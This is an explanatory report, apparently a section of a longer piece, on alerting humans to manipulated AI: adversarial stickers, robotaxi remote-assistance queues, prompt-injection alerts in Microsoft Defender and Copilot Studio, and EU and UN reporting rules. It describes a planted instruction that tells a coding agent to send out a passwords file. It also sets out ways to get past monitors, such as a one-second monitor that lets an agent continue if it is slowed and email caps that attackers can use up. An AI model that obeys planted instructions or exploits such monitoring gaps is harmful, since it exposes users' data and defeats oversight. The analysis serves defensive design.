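False news is harder for a person to check than a sign altered with stickers, because the text misleads both people and machines. CNBC and Reuters journalists repeated the false tariff headline in 2025. If a trading program had paused its orders and alerted an employee to check the headline, the employee would have seen the same words on television. An employee can help only by using a source the program lacks, such as a phone call to the press office.

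Computed patterns can also influence people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several image classifiers, then showed people the photographs for less than a tenth of a second. The changes made people more likely to choose the wrong label. A remote assistant usually has longer to look, so the effect is probably small in practice.

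### The seconds before a takeover

Even a driver who understands the alert needs time to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers taking over from automated systems, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are busy with another task, especially one that takes thought.

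At 50 km/h, a car covers 38 metres in 2.72 seconds and 275 metres in 19.79. Firm braking adds about 14 metres, so an average driver would need the alert at least 52 metres before the stop line. In the laboratory test of the stop-sign stickers, the camera was never more than 40 feet (12 metres) from the sign, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds. If a detector needs to be that close to recognise the stickers, the car has to brake by itself and inform the driver afterwards.

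The review also cites 1,143 real takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so ordinary owners may be slower.

A quick takeover isn't always safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that safety also depends on how well drivers understand the situation and how much they are already looking at and thinking about. A driver can grab the wheel after one second and still swerve, so in addition to takeover time, researchers measure braking, steering and how close the car came to a collision.

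Most of these experiments measure takeover time from the moment the car issues a takeover request. A car that doesn't detect an attack won't issue one. The same paper notes that many interventions in cars with driver assistance are initiated by the driver, so there is no request to measure from. If an attack passes the detector, the takeover time would have to include the time the driver takes to realise that something is wrong.

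### The San Francisco power cut

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it sends requests for help to remote staff. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

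*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the figures that Waymo later disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or about two per car. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on, and in the other 4 percent someone had to retrieve it.

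The city's calls to Waymo also went unanswered for long periods. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city recorded 42 incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

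Nobody had attacked the cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves, according to Fortune (2025). But an attack that made many cars doubtful at once would create the same kind of queue. In simplified form, the queue grows like this:

growth per minute = requests per minute − free staff / minutes per request

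In an invented example, 20 available assistants each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. They keep up when 35 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of seven and a half minutes. A service that copes well every day can therefore fail when demand rises by less than half.

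Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately may not show staff which cars those are.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change was to make its cars request confirmation less often. It sent the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company had introduced these requests in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

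That remedy makes sense for a power cut, because one reliable report explains thousands of dark signals. It would do less against an attacker who puts up a confusing pattern at a busy junction, because no utility company would report the pattern. The first evidence would be the cars' requests, and staff would need to see that they all came from one place.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had revised its response to power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents. It did not say how many staff it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo had given its hotline staff more training and created a kind of triage system to rank problems by urgency. Triage would have helped the ambulance, because staff could have dealt with a car blocking it before answering routine questions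 from other cars. The city also wanted Waymo to connect its software directly to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing.

### How many people answer the cars

On February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The company was then providing 400,000 rides a week. By November it was providing more than half a million, according to Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026), so the February ratio may be out of date.

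China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), and has since relaxed the rule. That ratio isn't directly comparable to Waymo's, because Waymo's assistants answer a question, usually within seconds, and move on to the next car instead of watching the cars.

Whether one person for 43 vehicles is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help. None of the seven companies investigated in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, would disclose this rate. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. This suggests that assistants have spare capacity on an ordinary day, but it is little evidence of how they would cope when hundreds of cars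 are stuck on the same problem.

The senator's report focuses more on transmission delays, which average 150 milliseconds one way for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. That difference hardly matters when a car is stopped and waiting for an answer. In San Francisco, cars waited minutes because of the queue.

Companies can reduce the harm by designing their systems to stay safe when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that if no specialist responds, the truck moves to safety, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar design for when a vehicle loses its connection. Both designs depend on having somewhere safe to pull over, which is less certain on a gridlocked street than on a freeway.

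### A quick answer that was wrong

A fast reply can also make things worse. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but an assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt.

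In the weeks after the incident, all seven companies in the senator's investigation said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed it. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant was wrong.

Chow's rule for when to hand over, in its simple form, assumes that the person is always right. If the person is right with probability r, and a wrong answer from either side does the same harm E, then handing over costs H + (1 − r)·E. The rule becomes:

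act only if p > r − H/E

In the earlier example of a suspicious road sign, the system was right with probability 0.9947 after an alarm, and H/E was 0.002. With a perfect assistant, the car should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 0.998, so it should ask here. If the assistant is right 99 percent of the time, that threshold falls to 0.988, and asking does more harm than good. Asking is worthwhile only if the assistant is right more than 99.67 percent of the time. Slowing down for another look can still be the best choice, because it doesn't depend on the assistant.

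This calculation assumes that any sign is equally likely to fool the person and the classifier. People are much less vulnerable than classifiers to computed patterns, so a human answer is most useful when the alarm suggests that kind of attack. For a school bus in plain view, the car's own classification was better than the human answer.

### What to put in an alert

A useful alert lets the recipient judge the evidence and respond without first having to investigate. Here is how one might look for a car with a suspicious sign, and for an email agent that may have read a planted instruction:

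| | Remote assistant for a car | Administrator of an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Full camera picture, with the sign marked | The original email, with the suspicious lines marked |
| Reason | Camera reads "45 mph", but the map has a stop sign here | Agent tried to send files to an address found only in this email |
| Already done | Stopped at the line, hazard lights on | Held the message, paused the task |
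| Time left | Car will pull over in 40 seconds | No deadline, message stays on hold |
| Choices | Stop sign, speed limit, can't tell | Delete, send, ask the user |

The alert should include the original input, because any summary comes from the system that may have been fooled. If the Austin assistant had received only the car's question, without a clear picture of the bus, the assistant would have had to guess. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what was on the screen.

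The evidence for explaining alerts is mostly about what people want. Nearly half of the dirty-road group in Zhang and colleagues' survey asked for the AI's reasoning, and the security staff in Alahmadi and colleagues' study wanted alarms they could explain and put in context. X-Detect's pictures of matching points on a bottle are a good example of an explanation. But a clear explanation could make a false alarm more convincing.

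San Francisco's records suggest that alerts should include what the system has already done and how much time is left. The ambulance crew called a second time only to ask when help would arrive. A message with the car's status and an expected arrival time would have spared them that call and might have led them to choose another route sooner. The same details would help remote staff decide which of 300 waiting cars to answer first.

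The deadline also limits how much an alert can contain. A driver with three seconds can use a chime and a couple of words, while the picture and the reason for the alert can go to the company for later review. A remote assistant with 40 seconds can look at the picture and the reason too.

The assistant's choices should include "can't tell". A person who has to answer yes or no will sometimes guess, and the car will act on the guess as it would on a confident answer. A "can't tell" could send the question to a second assistant. If each assistant is wrong one time in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

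## Who has to be alerted, and what do the rules require?

The person using an AI system can stop the current task when an alert appears. An administrator can protect everyone else in the organisation, and the developer can fix the system for other customers. If an attack does harm, a public authority may also have to be told. Inside the organisation, software settings largely determine who receives an alert.

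### A hidden instruction and the security console

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent about a project, and the agent opens a page of documentation. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read a file of passwords on the programmer's computer and send the contents to an outside address. Microsoft uses a similar example to explain a preview feature of Defender, its security software. The feature works with two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, which let Defender scan the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. Defender should find the hidden instruction in the tool response containing the page, before any data leaves the computer.

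Defender's response to a detection depends on the mode an administrator has chosen. In block mode, Defender stops the action. The agent's window shows what Defender stopped and why, and Windows displays a separate notification. In audit mode, Defender records the detection and lets the agent continue. In both modes, Defender sends the security team an alert called "Suspicious AI prompt injection", with the agent's name, the chain of programs involved and recommended actions. Defender also combines related alerts from several products into one *incident*, so that an analyst can see the planted instruction together with, for example, a suspicious sign-in.

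According to Microsoft's setup guide, alerts in block mode range in severity from Low to Critical, depending on the risk, while every alert in audit mode is Informational. That suits a trial period, when the team is still finding out how many alerts are false. But an attack that may be rated Critical when Defender blocks it is rated Informational when it succeeds in audit mode, so an administrator who sorts alerts by severity will see it last. The guide recommends one to two weeks of review in audit mode on a few devices, then audit mode on more devices before any blocking, so someone has to read the Informational alerts throughout that period.

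### Which alerts send an email

Defender also monitors AI applications that companies run in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* gives each type of alert a fixed severity. By default, Microsoft emails only the owners of the cloud subscription, and only about High alerts, which leads to these results:

| Event | Severity | Email by default |
|---|---|---|
| A user tries to override the model's rules, and the filter blocks it | Medium | No |
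| The same, but the filter only detects it | Medium | No |
| Someone sends instructions in invisible characters | High | Yes |
| A tool gives an agent a known phishing link | High | Yes |
| An application calls a tool in an unexpected way | Low | No |

An attempt to override the rules gets the same severity whether or not the filter stopped it. An unexpected tool call ranks lowest because applications also use tools in new ways for harmless purposes, but it may be the only sign of a planted instruction that looked ordinary to the filter.

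To limit alert fatigue, the service sends each address at most four emails a day about High alerts, two about Medium ones and one about Low ones. An attacker could use up the four High-alert emails with crude attempts before making a careful one. The later alert would still appear in the console, but nobody would be emailed about it. Another problem is that the subscription's owner may be a manager who isn't on duty at night. Administrators can add other recipients and lower the severity that triggers an email.

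Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes a setting that controls whether alerts include the suspicious part of the prompt or response. When it is off, an administrator learns that someone may have attempted an injection but has to look elsewhere for the wording needed to judge the alert. These alerts also rely on the cloud service's content filter, and Microsoft's *Overview* warns that removing the filter can impair detection.

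### When no answer means yes

Copilot Studio lets office staff build agents without writing code. In September 2025, Microsoft released a preview that let customers connect a monitoring system to these agents. Before an agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the monitor the user's prompt, the chat history, the planned tool calls and the identities of the agent and user. The monitor has one second to approve or block the plan. If it doesn't respond in time, the agent continues.

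This design keeps a broken monitor from halting every agent in the company, but it also lets an attacker who can slow the monitor down switch off the protection. No person can review a plan in one second, so the administrator can only check the logs afterwards.

When Defender is the monitor, it blocks a suspicious tool call, notifies the user and creates an alert in the console. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, the alert appears in the console only if there is a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Without it, Defender still blocks the call, but the security team isn't alerted. Trent, in a newsletter about a related product, Agent 365, recommends leaving the default audit rule on and adding blocking rules for clear threats. Detections in Agent 365 become searchable records but don't necessarily open an incident, so staff may have to look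 for them.

Microsoft Defender's email product stops some attacks before they reach the agent. Since July 2026, it has by default quarantined messages when it detects a prompt injection with high confidence, according to a Microsoft notice (2026).

All these alerts go to the customer's own staff. The staff can send false alarms to Microsoft for analysis, but they largely decide whether to tell the developer of the agent or its model about a real attack. For some systems, EU law will require them to do so.

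### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for sensitive uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for regulated products take effect on August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

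Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction to the AI in white text on a CV. Article 15 concerns the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must make the system resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its output. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. Resilience is therefore compulsory, but detection is required only where appropriate. A provider could argue that no available detector is reliable enough to be worth installing, and detectors' record against adaptive attackers would support that argument.

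Another paragraph of Article 15 covers unintended errors and faults, for which backup or fail-safe plans are one suggested remedy. This paragraph would apply to mud on a camera lens, while the one on attacks would apply to a sticker designed to fool the system. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and want the law to use terms closer to those of machine learning research.

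Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. It does not require any particular alarm. A CV-ranking tool with a stop button and a clear display could comply and still give no sign that a CV contained hidden text.

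Article 26 sets duties for the *deployer*, here the company that is hiring. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. One hidden instruction that a recruiter notices and deletes is probably not serious enough to require this.

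### Reports after harm

Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The outer limit is 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to RGPD's *Article 73*. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the limit is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

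A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the provider can't be reached, for instance because it hasn't answered within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

A blocked attack does not count as a serious incident, however dangerous it might have been, so an authority may hear of an attack that injured somebody without hearing of the many failed attempts before it. The provider also has to connect the harm to its system. If the detector missed the manipulation, the logs may show only a wrong answer given with high confidence, and the provider may report an ordinary error.

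Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, which already apply. They must protect the model against cyber attacks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The reporting duty could cover an attack on an email agent that is not high-risk, but again only if the harm is serious.

### What carmakers have to detect

Cars mostly fall outside these articles. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves AI in type-approved vehicles to vehicle law, although the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The main rules on attacks are in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply it, so it doesn't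 bind the robotaxis in San Francisco.

Regulation 155 is stricter about detection than the AI Act. A carmaker must equip each type of vehicle with measures to detect and prevent cyber attacks and to preserve evidence for later analysis. It must also monitor continually for attacks, including on cars it has already sold, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. An authority checks these processes before it approves the vehicle, and the certificate for them is valid for at most three years.

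The deadlines are much looser. The carmaker has to deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response, and report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. The regulation doesn't require the car to alert its driver.

An annex lists the threats that every carmaker must consider, including false satellite-navigation messages, interference with sensors, and a magnet held against a gearbox sensor to falsify its readings. As the magnet example shows, an attack can count even if nobody breaks into the software. But the annex doesn't mention an altered road sign, a projected image or a pattern on another vehicle. Its countermeasure for physical tampering is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help against a sticker on a public sign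 because the attacker never touches the car. For falsified driving data, however, the annex suggests a consistency check that compares different sources of information.

### Five seconds on the trading floor

EU law sets the shortest time limit for trading firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must monitor all of that trading in real time for signs of disorder. The trader in charge and a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader must both do this monitoring. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. A parallel rule on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the same limit for trading venues, on the grounds that a slower alert would not be effective.

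The firm must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling doesn't reverse completed trades, so it can't undo a sale that a program made in the first second after a false headline. The firm's systems must also automatically block orders outside set limits on price and size, and switch off a strategy that has run a set number of times until a designated employee turns it back on.

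These rules also require risk and compliance staff to have the skill to follow up automatic alerts and the authority to challenge traders. Once a year, the firm must test its systems and controls at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Before the San Francisco power cut, a similar test of Waymo's remote assistance might have shown that requests could queue under heavy load.

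But the monitoring covers the firm's trading, not the news that prompted it. If a program normally sells up to 1,000 shares a minute and a planted story makes it sell 900 a minute, the order flow looks normal and no alert follows. The firm must promptly tell its authority about material breaches of its physical or electronic security, but a false post on a public website breaches neither. A separate surveillance system must look for market manipulation by the firm and its clients. It might catch a hoaxer who trades through that firm and raise an alert the next day.

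### Stickers and planted posts

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | UN Regulation 155 | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it detect manipulation? | Must resist it, and detect it "where appropriate" | Yes, for cyber attacks on vehicles | Must detect disorderly or manipulative trading, not false news |
| Who must be told? | Provider and market surveillance authority | Approval authority or its technical service | Monitoring staff, and the authority after a material security breach |
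| How fast? | Deployer immediately, provider within 15, 10 or 2 days | At least once a year | Staff within five seconds, authority "promptly" |

Neither of the first two columns clearly covers a sticker on a road sign. The AI Act's articles don't apply directly to the car, and Regulation 155 doesn't name the attack. The regulation requires carmakers to assess "any other relevant risk", so an authority could insist that stickers are one, but a carmaker could reply that the camera and its electronics worked as designed. Even if the carmaker detected the sticker and reported it, the report might reach the approval authority months later. The carmaker wouldn't have to send the report to the road authority, which could clean the sign.

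The rules cover planted posts even less. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes neither trading shares nor answering questions about the news. EU market abuse law forbids knowingly spreading false information that gives misleading signals about a share, but that ban applies to whoever posts it. No rule in the table requires the trading firm to check whether a headline is true. A private investor who connects an AI agent to a brokerage account isn't an investment firm, so the monitoring duties don't apply to them.

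NIST, the US standards institute that tested face recognition software, publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it updated in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. It classifies altered physical objects as *evasion*, its term for inputs that make a trained model err, and has a separate class for instructions planted in material that a language model processes. A carmaker could use it to add stickers to the risks it assesses under Regulation 155, and a security team could use its terms to describe an attack to the model's developer. A false headline fits the taxonomy less well, because the model has processed the text as intended.

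The taxonomy also describes the limits of known defences, which helps anyone deciding whether detection is "appropriate" under Article 15. It doesn't set an acceptable false alarm rate or a reporting deadline. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, recommends that organisations tell the people affected about incidents and errors, and document how they respond. A company following it could decide to report a sticker to the road authority the same day.
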